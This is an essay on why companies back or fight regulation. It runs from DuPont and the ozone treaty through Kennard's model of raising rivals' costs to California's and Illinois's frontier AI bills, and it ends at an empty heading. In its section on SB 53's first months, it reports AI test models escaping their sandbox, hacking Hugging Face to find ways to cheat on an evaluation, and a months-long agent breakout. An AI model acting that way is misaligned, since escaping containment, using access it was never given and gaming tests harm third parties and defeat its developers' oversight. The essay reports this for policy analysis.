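British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont declared it "prudent to limit world-wide emissions of CFCs" and supported a United Nations treaty to do so. Governments adopted the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, a year later. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that it froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels. The treaty also required a 50% cut by the end of the century.

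In early March 1988 DuPont was still unwilling to go further, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, said the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Three weeks later the company announced it would stop making CFCs, giving up sales of $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. An international team of scientists had just reported that ozone levels over some densely populated areas had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969.

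DuPont said it had followed the science, and the timing in 1988 supports this. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. But DuPont had already spent two years preparing to move into substitutes, so it had less need to discuss the finances. Science explains the 1986 decision less well, because DuPont wrote in its statement that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone and that large uncertainties remained. It did sensibly argue for caution on the grounds that CFC production was growing again and scientists would need many more years to determine a safe rate of growth.

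DuPont also expected regulation. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating, and Steed thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. Rules that applied only in the United States would have put DuPont at a disadvantage against European producers, as the aerosol phase-out had. A treaty would bind the Europeans too, and would probably allow more time. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. In 1987 DuPont told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a critical history of the company. DuPont therefore supported the Protocol partly because it preferred a treaty to a stricter American law.

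A limit could also make money for DuPont. The two most common CFCs earned little profit. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and they were difficult enough to make that DuPont would have few competitors. But customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs. DuPont said in its statement that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to commercialise substitutes, and estimated that with such incentives they could be available in about five years. A limit would give the substitutes one of the favours on Stigler's list, protection from a competing product, although DuPont made that product too.

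DuPont had published findings on possible substitutes in 1980 and could have asked for a limit then, so the prospect of profit alone does not explain the timing. Most likely, the ozone hole made some limit probable, and DuPont then backed one under which it expected to do well. Its rivals' behaviour fits this explanation. The French producer Atochem had the same scientific evidence but opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. European producers had kept their aerosol business and suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough in substitutes. Some observers have suggested that DuPont changed sides because its patents were expiring, but company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that this had no influence.

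### What the Montreal Protocol achieved

Governments agreed in 1990 to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 international scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

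The ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress, because it also depends on the weather. In 2025 the hole was among the five weakest since 1992. Its maximum ozone deficit was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News (2026). NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributed the greater loss to weather and said that the long-term recovery was still on track.

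DuPont's 1986 statement gives some idea of what might have happened without a treaty. All the models of the time predicted significant ozone loss if CFC emissions reached three to five times their 1986 level. The industry expected growth of several per cent a year, and at 3% a year emissions would have tripled by about 2023. Some countries would probably have cut some uses anyway, as the United States had with aerosols, but growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had already more than offset that cut.

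The switch to substitutes also cost users less than the price difference suggests, because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator or air conditioner. The Montreal Protocol was clearly better than no treaty.

The treaty still exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. Many CFC substitutes also warm the climate. So far 164 parties have ratified a later amendment that phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of substitutes without chlorine. The WMO expects the phase-down to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

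### The limits DuPont did not want

DuPont continued to resist limits that did not suit it. In January 1990 it testified that moving the CFC phaseout up to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry warnings about regulation. A year later, when its substitutes were further along, it encouraged the EPA to speed up the phaseout. President George H. W. Bush then set a deadline at the end of 1995, earlier than the date DuPont had warned about. Maxwell and Briscoe found in 1997 that CFC use had fallen faster than DuPont expected and that the high price of substitutes had not been a major obstacle.

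DuPont also misjudged its customers. Electronics makers had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and DuPont hoped to sell them a replacement. Instead, they switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

Companies also disagreed over hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that still destroy some ozone, and their positions depended a good deal on what they planned to sell. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs and told Congress that they were necessary, but Congress limited them in 1990. The British producer ICI had moved more decisively into HFCs. In the negotiations, the United States had led the campaign against CFCs, but most European governments now pressed for earlier limits on HCFCs. Falkner attributes this near reversal to the companies' product strategies.

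DuPont's support was still useful evidence about cost. The industry had argued for years that limits were impractical, so the case for a phase-out became much stronger when the largest producer conceded that substitutes could be ready in about five years. DuPont also backed this claim by spending over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. None of this helped show how much damage CFCs did, which outsiders had to learn from atmospheric scientists.

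Restricting the supply of CFCs would raise their price and give the remaining producers, including DuPont, a windfall. In 1990 Congress kept the limits and taxed the windfall. A critic who objected to DuPont's profits could have supported both the phase-out and the tax.

### Alcoa, Noranda and the 2009 climate bill

DuPont expected to profit mainly by selling something new. A company can also gain from a rule while selling the same product, if the rule costs its competitors much more. The political scientist Amanda Kennard studied this possibility using the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a cap-and-trade bill that would have capped the country's greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed the bill in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate.

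*The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) begins with two American aluminium producers that took opposite sides on a bill to limit carbon emissions. Alcoa was among the bill's most vocal supporters and had helped found the business coalition whose draft served as the bill's model. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico if it became law. Energy makes up about a fifth of the cost of producing aluminium. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70% of its smelting, while Noranda's only smelter, in Missouri, bought its power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal. The limit would therefore have raised Noranda's costs far more than Alcoa's.

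### How a costly rule can raise a company's profit

Kennard's model shows how large such a difference has to be. In it, two companies make the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price is *a*, which represents the size of the market, minus their combined output. A rule of strictness *r* adds *r*/*F* to the cost of each unit, where *F* measures how easily a company adjusts. The model leaves out all other production costs.

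Each company chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. When neither wants to change its output, each company's profit is

(*a* + *r*·*g*)² / 9, where *g* = 1/*F*(rival) − 2/*F*(own).

The rule raises a company's profit only if *g* is positive, which requires the company to adjust more than twice as easily as its rival. In this market, the price rises by about 33 cents when either company's unit cost rises by $1. A company therefore loses about 67 cents per unit when its own cost rises by $1, and gains about 33 cents per unit when its rival's does. So the rule helps the company only if it raises the rival's cost by more than twice as much as the company's.

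Suppose *a* is 9, *r* is 1, and *F* is 5 for the first company and 1 for the second. The rule adds 0.20 to the first company's unit cost and 1.00 to the second's.

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 3.00 | 3.40 |
| Output of the company that adjusts easily | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Output of its rival | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Profit of the company that adjusts easily | 9.00 | 10.24 |
| Profit of its rival | 9.00 | 5.76 |
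| Buyers' gain | 18.00 | 15.68 |

*Buyers' gain is the difference between what the product is worth to buyers and what they pay.*

The rule raises the first company's costs, but it raises the price by twice as much, and the company also takes some of its rival's sales. Salop and Scheffman described this as raising rivals' costs. If the first company had an *F* of 2, the rule would add 0.50 to both its unit cost and the price, and its profit would stay at 9. With an *F* of 1.5, its profit would fall and it would oppose the rule, even though it would still adjust more easily than its rival.

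The profit formula doesn't include the rule's benefit to the public. The two companies together lose 2.00 and the buyers lose 2.32, so the rule is better than no rule only if it prevents more than 4.32 worth of harm to everyone else. It might prevent harm worth 50, or it might prevent none because the regulators chose the wrong pollutant. The first company earns 10.24 in both cases, so it has the same reason to support the rule.

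The first company's support can even disappear when the rule improves. Suppose a new technology cuts the rival's cost of complying from 1.00 to 0.40 per unit, and the rule prevents as much pollution as before. The combined loss to companies and buyers falls from 4.32 to 2.34, which makes the rule better for the public. But the first company's profit falls back to 9, so it no longer has any reason to lobby for the rule. Kennard similarly proves that helping the company that finds it harder to adjust, for example with free permits, can lead to weaker regulation, because its competitor then lobbies less for a strict rule.

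### Does the model explain Alcoa?

The model fits Alcoa less well once imports are considered. The United States imported about 60% of the aluminium it used, and foreign smelters would not have had to comply with the bill. In Kennard's extension of the model to imports, a domestic company needs a larger advantage to gain from the rule when it has more foreign competitors. With two domestic and two foreign companies, one domestic company must adjust more than four times as easily as the other to gain. The first company in the example would still gain with two foreign competitors but would lose with four.

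The way aluminium is priced also makes it hard to apply Kennard's model to Alcoa. In the model, the company that adjusts easily profits because the rule pushes up the price. But Kennard notes that the London Metal Exchange sets the aluminium price daily and that producers cannot pass on their costs. If the world price barely moved, Noranda's higher costs would have done little for Alcoa, which would still have had to pay for its own emissions.

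Alcoa may also have supported the bill because it contained special provisions for industries that use a lot of energy and face foreign competition. In Kennard's data, companies in such industries were about as likely to support the bill whether or not their competitors faced high costs. She suggests the provisions may explain this.

### Kennard's evidence from lobbying

Kennard tested the main idea on a much larger group, starting with 8,216 publicly traded American companies in 276 industries. She counted a company as a supporter if it had both disclosed lobbying and publicly supported the bill. She estimated how much the bill would cost each company's competitors from the share of them in postcodes where power generation relied heavily on coal and, separately, from the share in postcodes with coal reserves.

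Companies whose competitors faced high costs were more likely to support the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure went with a rise of about 70% in the probability of support, from a base rate of 0.8% to about 1.4%. A company's own location in a coal area had no statistically significant effect, which suggests that costs relative to competitors mattered more than a company's own costs.

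The evidence is suggestive, but Kennard stresses that it is only correlational. Missing data reduced the samples to 531 companies for the first measure and about 2,700 for the second. If 0.8% of companies were supporters, even the larger sample would contain only about two dozen. In the supplement to *The Enemy of My Enemy*, the estimate based on coal reserves remained significant after a statistical correction for rare events, but the one based on coal power did not.

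Share prices provide some separate support. Kennard compared manufacturers' returns in the ten days after the House vote with the returns predicted from the stock market's overall movement. On average the companies did worse than predicted, as expected from a costly bill. But in many industries a minority did better, so investors may have expected the bill to make those companies more profitable.

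Some companies that would gain from a rule may never say so. In Kennard's model, when a policymaker sees almost no value in regulation, the company that would benefit spends almost nothing on lobbying, while its rival keeps spending to prevent it. If lobbying also has a fixed cost, the supporter may not lobby at all. This matches the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty under President George W. Bush, when nearly all the companies that lobbied were opponents. An observer who heard only from them might have wrongly concluded that limits on carbon would hurt every company.

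### Xcel's reversal in Colorado

Companies can also be wrong about how a rule will affect them. In 2004 Colorado's voters approved a law requiring utilities to get some of their electricity from renewable sources, despite opposition from Xcel Energy, the state's largest utility. Kennard writes that once it took effect, Xcel discovered that the law was a far heavier burden on its biggest competitors, which ran older natural gas plants. These competitors had already paid off the plants' construction costs and could usually sell power cheaply, but the plants were less efficient, which put them at a disadvantage under the new standard.

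Xcel easily met its own obligations and gained market share. In 2007 it joined the successful campaign for a stricter standard. A Coloradan who followed the rule of thumb would have supported the first standard and distrusted the second, because Xcel had since learned how the first affected its competitors.

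## California's frontier AI bills from SB 1047 to SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, in 2025, then asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. That change took about a year, while Xcel took three years to go from opposing a renewable energy standard to campaigning for a stricter one. AI companies had already fought over similar rules in 2024, when California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

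### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make developers guard against catastrophes their models might cause. The version the California Legislature passed that August (*Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered a new model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million.

Before training such a model, a developer had to write and publish a safety plan, protect the model from theft, and be able to shut down every copy under its control. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire a third-party auditor every year. The bill also protected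 employees who warned the state about dangerous models.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could ask a court to make a developer obey the law before any harm occurred.

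### The companies and the capture charge

Google, Meta, OpenAI and many industry associations mobilised against SB 1047, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it shared the bill's goal of safe development but thought the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concern national security. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

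Wiener told an audience at the start-up incubator Y Combinator that technology companies had made the second argument before, when they predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and that the exodus did not happen, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Those who argued for federal rules were comparing SB 1047 with a law that Congress had not passed. Anthropic (2024), another frontier developer, told Newsom that federal rules might be best in theory but that it doubted Congress would act in time.

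Elon Musk of xAI was the only owner of a large AI developer who clearly supported the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, notes that Musk has long been interested in AI safety, and that the founder of one of the bill's sponsors also advised xAI. Musk was competing with OpenAI, but xAI would have had to follow the same rules, so the bill offered it no obvious advantage.

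Some critics nevertheless described the bill as a gift to the largest companies. The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) argued that the bill would help powerful firms stifle competition. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page by the trade group Chamber of Progress, quoted a critic who called the bill "a play for regulatory capture". The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also presented it as a ploy by market leaders, though both owned stakes in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Transformer found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill and that every major AI company either lobbied against it or belonged to a group that did.

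Companies don't usually lobby against their own plans, so the large developers' opposition to SB 1047 is good evidence that they were not behind it. It is weaker evidence about how the bill would have affected competition. As in Kennard's model, SB 1047 could have hurt smaller developers somewhat more than OpenAI and still given OpenAI a reason to oppose it.

SB 1047 was unlikely to favour large companies over start-ups, because it left out anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model. The 2008 toy law, by contrast, made the smallest makers pay the same testing fees as Mattel. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* adds that a licensing system might favour established companies, but that no company wants more liability. Critics who feared for start-ups had a better argument about the bill's effect on open models, which many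 start-ups use.

### Which objections matched the text

Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, which claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". SB 1047 did then require some statements to the state under penalty of perjury. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury means stating something one knows to be false, so developers who honestly failed to anticipate misuse would not be guilty of it.

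Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the complaint more carefully. It argued that company officers would have to swear to estimates of very uncertain risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the statements less informative. The worry was reasonable, and the legislature removed the perjury penalty in August.

The same letter was wrong about who would have to comply. It said the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way, but the bill put its duties on developers, meaning those who trained a covered model or did a very large amount of further training on one. The letter also said that three existing models exceeded a threshold in the bill, but that threshold was for further training of a covered model, and the letter compared it with the computing used to train models from scratch. The letter was right that the text it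 quoted set no minimum cost for further training, though the final version set one of $10 million.

Other opponents claimed that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety. The bill originally required "reasonable assurance", which it explicitly defined as less than certainty. The final text required "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for centuries. The amendments also dropped a planned regulatory agency and removed penalties for violations that neither harmed nor endangered anyone, but the trade association CCIA (2024) urged a veto, arguing that they had made only marginal changes.

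People who wanted strong rules misdescribed the bill too. Brookings wrote that the state could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) complained in *California SB 1047* that lobbying had turned the bill from a watchdog into a lapdog, and that the state could sue only after harm. Both overlooked the state's power to seek a court order earlier.

Meta's objections were more accurate. It said the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic had found the same thing in practice. Its leaders spent months writing a safety policy, but applying it to a product launch still uncovered many ambiguities.

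Meta also had a point about open models, which anyone can download and alter. Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li said the shutdown requirement would put an end to them, since a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The final text limited that requirement to copies the developer controls. But the developer also had to take reasonable care that altered copies would not cause critical harm, and Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from the open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company with a dangerous model might therefore have had to keep it closed. This would have hurt Meta, whose Llama models had more than 300 million downloads, and the start-ups that build on such models. Keeping dangerous models closed was also part of the bill's purpose, because a terrorist can use an altered copy as easily as the original.

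The Markup noticed that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little in their letters about whistleblower protections. Not all of the companies' staff shared their employers' view. Employees of leading AI companies told Newsom that the requirements were "feasible and appropriate", according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone opposed the bill for that reason, since the companies had wanted it to cover fewer models.

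### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's view of SB 1047 changed as the bill did. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told a legislative committee that it did not support the bill and listed the changes that would win its support. On 21 August, after the amendments, it wrote to Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but it was not certain. It described the new text as halfway between its own proposal and the original. Astral Codex Ten counts this letter as support, though Anthropic did not state support for the bill in it.

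| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| End most penalties for violations that have not caused harm | Mostly, but court orders remained possible |
| Let the quality of a safety plan count when a court judges "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Set a minimum cost for further training of a covered model | Yes, $10 million |
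| Drop rules on the pricing of computing and AI models | Yes |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, 72 hours |
| Drop identity checks on big customers of cloud providers | No |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers | No |

Some of these changes probably did the public little harm. The pricing rules, for example, had nothing to do with catastrophes. The change to penalties mattered more, and Brookings thought it made the bill much less protective. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a state that punished companies for choosing the wrong ones might force the whole industry into bad practices. Anthropic's more favorable view of the amended bill can't settle this disagreement, because a developer would welcome lighter penalties whether or not they made the public less safe.

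### SB 53

After the veto, a group of experts that Newsom had convened recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener wrote a new bill along those lines. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed the final version in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

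SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but puts its main duties on developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises those duties. A company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including AI-assisted weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of human control. It must also describe how it protects its models from theft. If unauthorised access or loss of control leads to injury or damage, the company generally has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 requires no outside audit and does not forbid the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

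Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, but still preferred federal rules.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Governor Newsom to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks as compliance with California's rules (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* warned that California might create a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to a 1970 environmental law that made housing much harder to build. OpenAI also argued that large companies could absorb the cost of such rules while early-stage teams often could not. Andreessen Horowitz also said the law put start-ups at a disadvantage. The law's revenue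 threshold of $500 million a year addresses most of that concern, since few early-stage teams earn that much.

### How much Anthropic's endorsement is worth

SB 53 largely required what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023 and told California in July 2024 that most frontier companies had something similar. Complying would take Anthropic little extra work, and any rival without a framework would have to write one. Anthropic would have had these reasons to endorse the bill even if safety frameworks did nothing to prevent catastrophes.

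A company's endorsement of a rule that matches its existing practice has little effect on an observer's estimate of whether the rule is good. Suppose the company would endorse 90% of the good rules that match its practice and 80% of the bad ones. Its endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, which raises a 60% chance that the rule is good to about 63%.

A company's endorsement is also weaker evidence that a bill is good when legislators have changed the bill to win that company over. If they keep removing whatever the company dislikes, it will eventually endorse the bill, whether they have removed pointless paperwork or the most useful protections. The supporters of SB 1047 amended it partly to soften the industry's opposition. SB 53 went further in the direction Anthropic had wanted, dropping the audits and giving companies 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had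 asked for the year before. The experts' advice may explain some of these changes better than any wish to please Anthropic. Still, an observer would learn more from comparing the two texts than from the endorsement.

In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic made a good argument against relying on disclosure alone. It warned that companies might "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval, so it also called for stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 fines companies that break its rules, but it doesn't add that kind of liability.

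A law that merely makes companies keep their existing promises can still do some good, because a company can abandon a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient. Wiener gave this as a reason to put such practices into law. "We don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years," he said, or what profit pressures they will face. Anthropic pointed out in 2024 that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its safety plan or its test results. The benefit of such a law is largest when competition gives companies a reason to break their promises.

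SB 53 does this only in part, because each company writes its own framework and can rewrite it. A company can still lower its standards, but it has to do so publicly, which is harder than quietly ignoring them.

By July 2024, Anthropic had applied its safety policy to two product launches, and it called the burden reasonable for a company that could afford to train a $100 million model. This was useful evidence about cost because it came from a company in a position to know, as did DuPont's statement that CFC substitutes were feasible. It also weakened rivals' claim that such plans were impractical.

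### The law's first months

Within weeks of taking effect, SB 53 faced a test of whether it could hold a company to its safety framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a new coding model without keeping to its own safety commitments. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied the allegation and that fines could run to millions of dollars. The group could allege a legal violation, rather than just a broken promise, because SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks.

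In a more serious incident in July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. The public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

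SB 1047 might have covered the hack. It defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. An incident could qualify even if nobody was hurt and the model was not on sale. Lawyers could argue about whether breaking into Hugging Face met the risk test, but OpenAI would have had to consider the question within 72 hours.

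These two episodes don't show whether SB 53 has made frontier models safer. Most of the frameworks it requires existed before the law, so publishing them was only a small change. Better evidence will come from whether companies follow the frameworks when doing so delays a product.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

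Less than three weeks later, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, endorsed four more California bills:

- SB 813, a process for approving independent organisations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405, registration and independence rules for AI auditors.
- SB 1119, age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864, screening rules for companies that make synthetic DNA.

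OpenAI's endorsement of these four bills was a smaller concession than it may appear. All four had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature. As Lehane describes them, AB 1864 regulates DNA companies, AB 1405 regulates auditors, and SB 813 sets up a system for approving assessors. Only SB 1119 clearly puts duties on OpenAI, and Lehane says it builds on protections that ChatGPT already has for teenagers. He also lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported" but does not mention that the company lobbied against it.

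OpenAI says that it reconsidered some of these bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. New evidence would explain its August request well, since the conduct it wanted the law to cover is almost exactly what its models had done to Hugging Face a month earlier. By August 2026, OpenAI could no longer regard such an escape as speculative, as it could have in 2025.

But Anthropic and Meta had similar evidence from their own models, and OpenAI asked first. Similarly, DuPont and Atochem had the same ozone science but took opposite positions on the treaty. A hack had damaged OpenAI's reputation, and Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests that the request could help it show regulators and investors that it cared about safety. Public pressure is therefore part of the explanation, but the hack produced both the pressure and the evidence, so nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered.

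The hack had also led OpenAI to tighten its security and monitoring, which it said brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law would impose similar costs on rivals that had not yet done the same. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could become a "moat" around established developers if it eventually applied to smaller ones, though he thought the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, but the $500 million threshold would protect most small developers as long as California keeps it.

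OpenAI's hope for a national standard explains its September endorsements of state bills better than the hack does, since DNA screening and children's chatbots have little to do with models that break into other companies' systems. OpenAI had also preferred federal rules in 2024 and 2025, but it had treated state laws as a threat to a uniform national system. Lehane now argued that if states adopted similar safeguards, these would become a national baseline that Congress could later write into law, an approach he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI was also asking Congress for mandatory national requirements. The hack probably determined when OpenAI changed its position.

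Someone who followed the rule of thumb would have supported SB 53 in 2025 because OpenAI fought it, and opposed strengthening it in 2026 because OpenAI asked for that. The second conclusion looks wrong. OpenAI's September proposal would require a company whose model breaks into somebody else's computers to give the victim prompt written notice. Companies should have to do this, because telling one organisation about one break-in is a small burden compared with the damage it might prevent.

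The proposal still covers only part of the problem, because the duty to notify would apply only after a model had got past another organisation's security and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or information. According to Constantin, a breakout by OpenAI's agents had gone on for months before the Hugging Face hack. California could also require developers to report such breakouts to the state before a model reaches anyone else's systems.

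## Illinois and Massachusetts in 2026: AI companies on opposite sides

OpenAI took about a year to change its mind about SB 53, but in Illinois it disowned the central provision of SB 3444 about a month after defending the bill. SB 3444 would have shielded AI developers from lawsuits over disasters, and Anthropic opposed it. By mid-May 2026, both companies supported a different bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Because the same legislature considered both bills in the same spring, they help test how much the rule of thumb depends on the date and on which company one watches.

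### The liability shield in SB 3444

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. It defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

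A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a report at release summarising its risk assessments.

The shield would therefore have protected developers who were merely careless. Suppose a developer carelessly released a model that helped a terrorist make a chemical weapon, and the attack did little property damage. The victims or their families could sue the developer if the attack killed or seriously injured 99 people, but not if it killed or seriously injured 100.

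The bill required little of developers in return. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds and precautions, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. The protocol also had to state whether outsiders would assess the risks, but the bill did not require them to. A developer could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The bill also accepted compliance with another state's similar framework, so a company that already followed SB 53 could probably have gained the shield without doing anything new.

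OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). A similar argument is reasonable for some liability shields, because a company that fears a ruinous lawsuit may hold back a useful model. But that argument supports shielding developers who take good precautions, which SB 3444 did not require. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible".

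Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* links OpenAI's lobbying to lawsuits from families who lost someone to suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The shield would not have helped OpenAI in those cases, because an individual death is far below the bill's threshold.

SB 3444 would have been worse than no new law. Victims of the worst disasters would have lost the right to sue a careless developer, and the public would have received documents much like those California already required.

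Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This slightly exaggerated the protection, because developers would still have been liable for harm they caused intentionally or recklessly. The shield would have protected Anthropic too, so its opposition is more informative than a company's complaint about a cost. When a company opposes a rule that would benefit it, an observer has some reason to think the rule is bad, whereas the rule of thumb leads to the opposite conclusion.

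Anthropic did not give up much by opposing the bill, though. Experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass, and Gizmodo described some of Anthropic's safety positions as marketing. If Anthropic believes it is less likely than its rivals to cause a disaster, it may also prefer to keep a liability that threatens them more.

### OpenAI's retreat

In mid-May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in SB 3444, according to a Transformer report that Miller quotes in *It's just a bill* (2026). Niedermeyer said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help states move towards a common national standard, and that some people had taken the company's silence about the safe harbor as an endorsement.

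This explanation doesn't fit the bill's text well. The shield is the first operative provision, and the safety protocol and the report appear only as conditions for getting it. Without the shield, SB 3444 would not have required a developer to publish anything. Public criticism is a more likely reason for the retreat. Transformer described outrage at OpenAI's endorsement, and Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI had called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

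SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), lists no amendments and shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

### The audit in SB 315

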